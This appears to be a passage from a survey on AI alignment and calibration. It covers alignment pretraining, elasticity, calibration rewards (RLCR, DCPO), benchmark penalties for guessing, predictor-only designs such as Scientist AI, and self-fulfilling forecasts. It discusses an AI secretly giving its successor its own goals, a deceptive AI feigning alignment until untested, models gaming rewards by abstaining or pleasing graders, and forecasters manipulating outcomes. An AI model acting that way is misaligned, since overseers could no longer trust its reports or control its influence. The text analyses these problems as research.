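In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most documents about AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1 percent of the training data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly. These included news articles, research papers and film summaries.

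The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the system's own. Articles and podcasts about AI safety were the source of 2,671 scenarios, and the artificial documents covered the situations in these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Except in the second column, the figures are for the scenarios from articles and podcasts.

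| Pretraining text | Base model | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Training on documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent in the base model, and the effect extended to scenarios without matching documents. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which shrank the difference from 36 percentage points to 22. The aligned documents also reduced average performance on seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

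After post-training, the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. But when they added such documents only near the end of base-model training, the misalignment rate rose to between 67 and 74 percent before post-training and was still about 10 points above the ordinary model's afterward.

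A starting rate of 45 percent is also weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. With two options, guessing randomly would give a rate of 50 percent, and so would always choosing the first option, because the researchers tested both orders. The order of the options affected the ordinary model most. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to recognize which action developers would prefer.

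The post-trained 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 reached similar rates without this method. With no special instruction, they chose misaligned actions 17 and 15 percent of the time, respectively. Their training differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the low rates, but it suggests that better ordinary training can achieve much of the same effect on this test.

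The documents also had narrow effects. They hardly changed the base models' scores on standard personality traits such as agreeableness, and fictional stories about good AI were much less effective than documents close to the test scenarios. Tice and colleagues note that their models were too weak for realistic tests in which an AI system acts over many steps. They trained each model only once and did not try reinforcement learning.

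### Whether models spring back

If post-training only hides the base model's dispositions, more training might expose them again. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning they resist moving away from their pretraining distribution and return to it easily.

Their theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset, an alignment dataset k times smaller, and a small amount of additional data. As the additional data grow, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to constant factors. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during supervised fine-tuning, so k is about 140.

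However, the theorem treats the model as if it learned all three datasets at once, weighted by size. Real models learn from them in order, and recent data can have far more influence than its size suggests. In one experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about aligned AI made up less than 0.1 percent of the training data but came at the very end, and the base model's misalignment rate fell from 45 to 1 percent. The theorem also assumes a particular distribution of text, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

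Researchers tested whether models resist fine-tuning by saving three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the responses of later ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes barely, as with 0.1719 and 0.1721. The difference may not be due to a pull from pretraining. A later version trained on earlier responses is returning toward a state it has already been in, and the earlier responses may also simply be easier to predict.

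To test whether fine-tuned models return to their earlier behavior, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe responses, then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models with more positive or safe training scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. This shows that a small amount of opposing data can undo fine-tuning, but not that models return to their earlier behavior without such data.

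Tice and colleagues ran a better test by training their post-trained models on harmless data, another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. An earlier draft had reported that the rates moved back toward base-model levels, but that finding did not hold up in this larger test.

*Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a survey of work on the method, attributes the stability of the model trained on aligned documents to elasticity, which would help developers. But the ordinary model didn't drift back toward its base-model rate, so this experiment gives no evidence of elasticity. Other studies have found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so the outcome probably depends on the data and the behavior.

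Fine-tuning on harmful data easily overcame alignment pretraining. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently prevented this. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad advice to a model's general behavior emergent misalignment.

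### Dispositions that the data do not determine

A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* raised a more basic objection, which compares an aligned AI system with one that pretends to be aligned until it is sure that nobody is testing it. If both would act identically in every document, both hypotheses give the documents the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the documents don't change the odds between them. The same problem arose with the direct translator and the human simulator, which gave identical answers throughout training.

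The survey's author replied that developers could write documents in which AI systems never betray people, despite many opportunities over centuries. Such documents would be evidence against a pretender that eventually betrays people, but not against one that waits for a situation the documents never describe. The objection depends on the assumption that training behaves like Bayesian inference. If it doesn't, the optimizer or the architecture might favor one disposition over the other, but minimizing the loss would still be no reason to expect the better one.

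## Rewards and tests under which accurate confidence is the best policy

Reinforcement learning encourages overconfidence when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a proper loss back into the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and then its confidence in that answer, a number q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

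c − (q − c)².

The subtracted term is Brier's squared loss. At 90 percent confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected squared loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the rain example. The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence to state is p, its probability of being correct, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. Giving the first with 70 percent confidence yields an average reward of 0.49, and giving the second with 30 percent confidence yields 0.09. Claiming certainty in the first answer lowers its average reward from 0.49 to 0.40.

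A model that maximizes this reward always gives its best answer, so repeated samples will agree even when it is unsure. RLCR therefore calibrates the confidence the model writes down but does nothing to preserve semantic confidence, which depends on how the sampled answers vary.

### Proper losses that pay for wrong answers

A reward made of the squared loss alone would encourage wrong answers. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right would receive an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 when p is 50 percent and 0 when the answer is certainly wrong. The best policy on any uncertain question would therefore be to write nonsense and report zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained an accurate model on this reward, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

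A point for correctness fixes this for the squared loss, but not for every proper loss. With the logarithmic score, an honest model's expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right gets an average reward of about −0.19, while a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. A genuine attempt gets a higher average reward than a surely wrong answer only if its chance of being right is above about 65 percent.

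Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have this flaw. Suppose a model that states confidence q gets f(q) if its answer is correct and g(q) if it is wrong. If the model states its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). In a proper scheme f rises with confidence and g falls, so this difference is smallest at zero confidence. The reward therefore never favors a worse answer as long as f(0) is at least g(0). RLCR just meets this condition, because both values are 0. Doubling the squared loss violates it, because a correct answer with zero confidence then gets −1 while a wrong one still gets 0. The logarithmic score also violates it, because a correct answer with zero confidence gets minus infinity.

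Tan and colleagues trained three small models with a range of rewards. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several supplied documents, and the modified version leaves out two of them at random. These are some of the accuracies for Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
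| Correctness minus squared loss (RLCR) | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared loss | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

On modified HotpotQA, the flawed rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, where an honest attempt is least likely to succeed. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. On ordinary HotpotQA, the flaw had little effect. Damani and colleagues had found the same contrast. A model rewarded with the logarithmic score gave up completely on a toy task of predicting random draws, but still answered 59.5 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly.

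Even when a reward meets the condition, training may not reach the best policy. One reward that meets it, a hybrid of the squared and logarithmic losses, cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions from 53 to 33 percent. Safe rewards also differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. In most of the experiments, models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less ended up more overconfident.

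### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of the ordinary RLVR model.

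| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions, while accuracy fell by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE was 0.21, which is half that of RLVR but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. After training on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for RLVR.

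Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that RLCR models write before stating a number. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, while asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The RLVR model still had some information about its reliability. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. On mathematics, the same measure was barely better than chance, at 0.52 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

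Some of the good calibration scores within the averages are also coincidences. The RLVR model stated 85 to 100 percent confidence on almost every question, so it looked well calibrated on a test of common sense, where it happened to be right about 90 percent of the time.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a combined reward like RLCR's forces a tradeoff. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, which raised the model's confidence and reduced its variance from 0.006 to about 0.001.

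Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. On average across five sets of math problems, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent, and the ECE of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this measure can't exceed the ECE, so Ma and colleagues presumably averaged over the overconfident bins alone. Both measures improved for stated confidence, but its ECE was still 0.372.

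Ma and colleagues consider a model whose average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and which tends to be more confident when it is right. For example, suppose a model is right on 60 percent of its attempts, with 90 percent confidence when right and 80 percent when wrong. Its average confidence is 86 percent. Replacing wrong answers with right ones until accuracy reaches 70 percent raises average confidence to 87 percent, although the model was already overconfident. They prove that, in general, the gradient that improves such a model's accuracy points against the gradient that reduces its calibration error.

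In the example, though, calibration improves. Confidence rises by 1 point and accuracy by 10, so the gap between them shrinks from 26 points to 17. The proof misses this because Ma and colleagues hold accuracy fixed when they differentiate the calibration loss, even though they define that loss in terms of an accuracy that changes with the model. Let R be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence in the response. With squared error as the calibration loss, restoring the missing term gives an inner product between the two gradients of

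2(C − A)(Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)).

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its covariance with correctness can't exceed the variance of correctness. The expression is therefore never negative for an overconfident model, and the gradients don't conflict.

The calculation makes two other doubtful assumptions. The first is that the model can change the probability of each response independently, which a network with shared weights can't do exactly. The second is that confidence is higher for right answers. After ordinary GRPO, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so even on the original calculation the conflict over stated confidence would be slight.

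Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, may still work even if the proof doesn't explain why. With a single combined reward, a good answer with a badly chosen percentage can get the same score as a worse answer with a better percentage, and training applies that score to every token. DCPO instead rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and separately rewards the tokens of the stated confidence for being close to a target. The target is the average of that attempt's outcome, 0 or 1, and the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question.

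These are the averages over the five sets of problems:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, asked to state confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR and about equally well calibrated. The results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were similar, with an average accuracy of 64.5 percent for DCPO and 59.8 percent for RLCR. The last row of the table suggests that separating the rewards accounts for much of the benefit.

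It is less clear how much accuracy a model loses with RLCR compared with ordinary training. The GRPO model scored 60.4 percent when the prompt didn't ask for its confidence and 57.4 percent when it did. The RLCR model scored 0.9 points below the second figure. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the GRPO model had never trained with the prompt that asks for confidence. In Damani and colleagues' experiments with the same Qwen3-8B model, RLCR scored 0.9 points below RLVR on HotpotQA and 0.1 points above it on other datasets.

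Damani and colleagues also tried a form of separation, training only the analysis and confidence tokens of a finished RLVR model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent, but the ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. DCPO trains answers and confidence together from the start, which may explain why separation worked better in DCPO. *UCPO*, another 2026 paper, also separates the training signals, but for definite and uncertain responses, to stop models from exploiting rewards for uncertainty.

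DCPO measures the distance between a model's stated confidence and the target by absolute error, and Tan and colleagues point out that its reward isn't a proper score. Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 attempts right and can't tell which ones. The target is 0.8 for the right attempts and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Saying "80 percent" every time gives an average absolute error of 0.20, while the honest "60 percent" gives 0.24. Squared error would be an easy fix, since it would make 60 percent the best choice.

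### Tests that never reward "I don't know"

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose among models, training data and methods. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive to guess is why errors that begin in pretraining survive later training meant to remove them.

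They give the example of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 percent and o4-mini 20.2 percent. The original difference had come from GPT-5-mini's abstentions, which the score counted as failures.

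Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, could give any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even under its instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Adding a separate test for hallucinations wouldn't change the incentive much if the main scores still rewarded guessing.

### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

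Their proposal is to penalize errors and tell the model how large the penalty is. The benchmark chooses a threshold t, such as 75 percent. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75 percent as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67 percent.)

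School exams have long penalized wrong answers. Stating the penalty in the question matters because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on how the answer will be used. Someone asking what an acronym might stand for can tolerate a bad guess more easily than someone asking how many people an elevator can hold. To do well at many thresholds, a model has to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right and answer only when that estimate exceeds the threshold.

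RLCR's reward can be written as a weighted total of scores on such tests. A model that states a confidence of q takes a test at every threshold t and answers wherever t is below q. The test at threshold t has weight 2(1 − t). The weighted points add up to 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that other weightings of the thresholds also give rewards that favor honest confidence and never favor a worse answer.

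### Whether models respond

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA with stated thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 percent. These are the average scores when a wrong answer costs one point:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
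| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and with one exception the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they still abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better answering "I don't know" to every question.

The consistency check between two answers lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, but it raised every score when penalties were stated. Scores also rose when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

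In other studies, models responded even less to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that frontier models almost never abstained on school mathematics, medical questions or graduate-level science, despite explicit warnings of severe penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models almost never abstained even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best strategy. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference from the SimpleQA results, because a model might detect that it can't recall an obscure fact more easily than it detects a mistake in its reasoning. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) also found limits in how well models adapt their decisions to the stakes.

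*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain on medical questions consistently led to safer behavior, while larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference.

Training with the penalty works better than only mentioning it in a prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained models on logic puzzles with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed deduction for errors. Each deduction produced the model best suited to that level of risk. But a single deduction teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, then told it to answer everything and state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RLVR and 0.03 for RLCR.

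### Whether benchmarks have changed

The main benchmarks show few signs of change so far. Kalai and colleagues cite one recent developer report, on Claude Opus 4.6, that includes a "net score", the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Under this score, guessing raises the expected result only when the model is more than 50 percent confident. Published results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, include calibration error, but accuracy remains the main score.

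Publishing calibration error alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence has no calibration error. The squared loss alone fails as a reward for the same reason.

Stated penalties have drawbacks too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold, so a model could behave well on the benchmark and still guess in ordinary conversation. The scoring also doesn't account for useful hedges such as "I would guess 1912". *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that penalties ignore how a model spreads its probability, and proposes a score that distinguishes a model leaning toward other wrong answers from one leaning toward "I don't know".

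### Calibrated to the grader

All these rewards and tests depend on how correct answers are identified. Damani and colleagues prove their result for any yes-or-no signal, and the optimal confidence is the probability that the signal will be "yes". In their HotpotQA training, the signal was an exact match with a reference answer. A correct answer in different words counted as an error, so the reward taught the model to predict whether its wording would match.

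Kalai and colleagues note that many benchmarks use language models as graders, and that these graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A model trained with such a grader could get more reward by writing longer answers and stating higher confidence in them. Its confidence would match the chance that the grader marks an answer correct, which can be higher than the chance that the answer is correct.

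Human graders create the same problem when they share a mistaken belief. In the example of stomach ulcers in 1980, suppose that 90 percent of the doctors grading a model's answers would accept stress as the cause and 10 percent would accept a bacterium. Under RLCR, the model would maximize its reward by wrongly blaming stress with 90 percent confidence, which earns 0.81 on average, while naming the bacterium with 10 percent confidence earns 0.01. A stated threshold of 75 percent wouldn't make it abstain, because nine out of ten graders would mark the wrong answer correct.

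## Keeping the predictor and building the decision-maker separately

Calibration rewards are meant to repair the damage that reinforcement learning does to a model's probabilities. Another option is to train a model only to predict, leave it unchanged, and build a separate component to make the decisions. The bank in the earlier example does this by applying its own lending threshold to the model's predictions.

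The argument for building AI systems like this has three premises:

1. Minimizing a proper loss produces usable probabilities.
2. Training on rewards damages those probabilities.
3. People can add goals to good probabilities afterwards.

The premise about rewards holds when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, but RLCR shows that other rewards can improve calibration. Supporters of separation therefore also rely on a safety argument. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that training a system to achieve outcomes can give it goals that nobody intended, such as self-preservation. They expect a system that only explains and predicts to be safer.

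The earlier result that multicalibrated predictors can serve many different losses partly supports the premise that goals can be added later. But that result assumes that decisions don't change outcomes. For example, if a higher interest rate makes customers more likely to default, a bank needs a prediction for each customer at each rate.

### Asking a text predictor for useful work

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider how to get useful work from a model that only predicts text. They treat the model as a predictor of the world seen through "cameras", their name for the whole process that turns events into training data. A prompt adds the condition that some text exists, and the model predicts what comes with it. To get good research, you would give the model the opening of a document that only a good researcher would write.

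They tried this with a version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labeled the document as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. (The model had gone through post-training, which makes the result harder to interpret.)

The label made it likely that the document would claim to solve the problem, whether or not it did. A user can condition a text predictor on observations, but not on the facts behind them. For example, the user can condition on a camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding more observations, such as a date, a web address and favorable reviews from other experts. These make a real solution more likely but don't guarantee one.

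Asking for better work can also change who the model predicts wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by two human champions, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose a model gives human researchers a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing a convincing solution within a year, and gives a hostile AI system a 1 in 4,000 chance of publishing a convincing fake. If the prompt says that a convincing solution has appeared, there is a 20 percent chance that it is the fake. For a harder problem, where the human chance is 1 in 100,000 and the AI's chance is unchanged, that rises to 96 percent. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated model would produce the fake at those same rates.

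Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend prompting the model only for work that people could plausibly have done, and describing situations without powerful AI systems in the prompts. They think careful prompting might safely produce work as good as the best conceivable group of humans could do, but no better.

They also note that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can act as a form of conditioning, for instance by removing wrong answers from the starting model's distribution. So there is no sharp distinction between a predictor and a post-trained model. If answers are kept or removed based on human approval, the resulting model predicts what people would approve of.

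### Separating claims from facts

The Scientist AI proposal is to build a predictor that answers questions about the world instead of about documents. The 2025 version combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor mathematically. The paper comes from LawZero, a nonprofit Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025.

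If an ordinary base model is trained on medical books from before 1980, its training data contains the sentence "Stress causes ulcers". Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a certain textbook made this claim in a certain year. Only measurements, computed results and proven statements would appear as plain facts.

The claim itself, "stress causes ulcers", becomes an unobserved statement that may or may not be true. A second network, called the Explainer, generates such statements as possible explanations for the records. Whenever someone makes a claim, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements account for the data. A user can then ask whether stress causes ulcers instead of asking what a doctor would say.

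The target for these answers is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad range of theories, giving shorter ones more weight, and updating on all the data. The posterior can be wrong if the data are misleading. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest because its answers don't depend on the effects they will have.

The weak point is that no record shows what an unobserved statement should mean to the network. The network could take "stress causes ulcers" to mean "doctors accept that stress causes ulcers", which explains the textbooks at least as well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement must fit measurements, translations, contradictions and claims from many other sources, and that the intended meaning will usually explain all of these most compactly. This reply works best where the data include evidence that separates fact from accepted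 belief, such as records of ulcers that healed after antibiotics. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test, and say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The design is also far from complete. The 2026 paper states what labeling claims and facts must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, except in experiments, so developers would have to train the predictor from scratch.

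### Questions outside the training data

People often want to ask about cases that never occur in training, such as what will happen if a company releases a new kind of AI system. The loss doesn't cover these cases.

Even getting a model to predict the future is difficult. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from news articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, though not consistently, since it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. They think such models usually treat text from the future as fiction written today. Possible remedies are to attach dates and sources to the training text, or to train on documents in order of date, so that every prediction is a forecast. But training in date order mostly involves short-range forecasts, and a model could do well on these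 without being reliable decades ahead.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past. They also assume that, with enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people will ask it. A skeptic would want them to prove much of what this second assumption covers.

They address rare errors by requiring that questions about harm make up a minimum share of training. But many of these questions have no recorded answer, so training would have to push the predictor toward a posterior that nobody can compute exactly, by making its answers consistent with one another and with the data. Only experiments can show whether this works well enough on unfamiliar questions.

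### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The standard argument for proper losses assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, a forecaster can lower its expected loss by changing the outcome.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. When the newspaper publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

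f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, so that it is still correct after people have read it. That happens at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The expected squared loss is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which gives these values:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
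| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster that minimizes this loss announces that a bank run is certain. This is inaccurate, because the bank still has a 5.4 percent chance of escaping, but the announcement makes the outcome so predictable that the loss is lower than for any accurate forecast. With cross-entropy, the best forecast is about 97 percent, and a run then follows about 94 percent of the time. Both losses lead the forecaster to make a run very likely, although neither has a term that favors one.

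Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper loss. For any such loss, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but a different forecast scores better, even when the forecast only weakly influences the outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

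With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, developers can design a proper loss that makes the best forecast as close to self-consistent as they like. But the penalties have to vary enormously. A human forecaster might face stakes of millions of dollars for probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for probabilities near one half. Such a loss can still favor one self-consistent forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can make the error arbitrarily small.

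They also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes, using squared loss. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities it led to was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. They assumed that a forecast's effect is linear, so the results are only a rough guide to the errors to expect in practice.

### Past data and feedback

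Ordinary pretraining doesn't create this incentive. The outcomes in the corpus have already happened, so the model can lower its loss only by predicting them more accurately. If banks in the data suffered runs 10 percent of the time, predicting a run with 100 percent probability would raise the loss.

The incentive to manipulate outcomes can appear when developers choose between models using results from deployment. Suppose the newspaper tries one model that always predicts a 10 percent chance of a bank run and another that always predicts 100 percent, then keeps whichever has the lower squared loss after publication. It will keep the second, whose forecasts cause the bank runs they predict. Even if both models were trained entirely on old data, the selection alone would favor manipulation. A calibration reward such as RLCR's has the same flaw if the model's answer can affect whether the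 grader later finds it correct. Mathematics problems don't raise this concern because their correct answers don't depend on what the model writes.

Not all feedback has this effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, forecasts settle on a self-consistent value if the newspaper repeatedly retrains a model to match the latest observed frequencies, treating them as fixed each time. In the bank example, a forecast of 50 percent leads to runs 47.6 percent of the time, so the next model forecasts 47.6 percent, and later forecasts gradually fall to 10 percent. If the first forecast is above 60 percent, they climb to 90 percent instead. Both final forecasts match the probability of a run that they produce, but the first forecast determines which of the two the bank ends up with.

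Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. Developers also may not use those effects to choose between versions of the predictor. They may record later events as ordinary observations and train a future predictor on them. These restrictions remove the reward for steering events, but retraining can still settle on the 90 percent forecast.

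Minimizing the training loss on old data doesn't determine how a model will treat its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on such data neither rewards nor penalizes a model for taking that influence into account. The data do contain people reasoning about self-fulfilling predictions. When the model's forecasts start to matter, it might ignore their effects, or it might look for a forecast that will come true because it was made.

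### Asking about a world without the forecast

One way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. In a version described by Hubinger and colleagues, people commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. They ask the model to predict what happens when that number comes up, because its forecast then can't affect anyone who keeps the commitment.

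This works better for some purposes than for others. Suppose a run has a 20 percent chance of happening if no forecast is published. Once people read that figure in the newspaper, the chance falls to 15.8 percent and the forecast is wrong. Other AI systems might also guess what the forecast would have been and act on their guess. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the question would have to describe a world with no powerful AI systems.

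Bengio and colleagues also suggested in 2025 that the AI could make predictions about a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. The 2026 design instead treats publishing a forecast as an action with consequences. In the bank example, the predictor estimates the chance of a run for each forecast the newspaper might publish, and separate code picks one that remains correct after publication. The code could choose 10 percent because that forecast would stay correct and lead to the fewest runs.

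The choice still influences what happens to the bank, but it now follows a written rule that people can inspect and change. The predictor needs information about how readers respond to forecasts, which old data may not contain. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases where predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### Using a predictor to check agents

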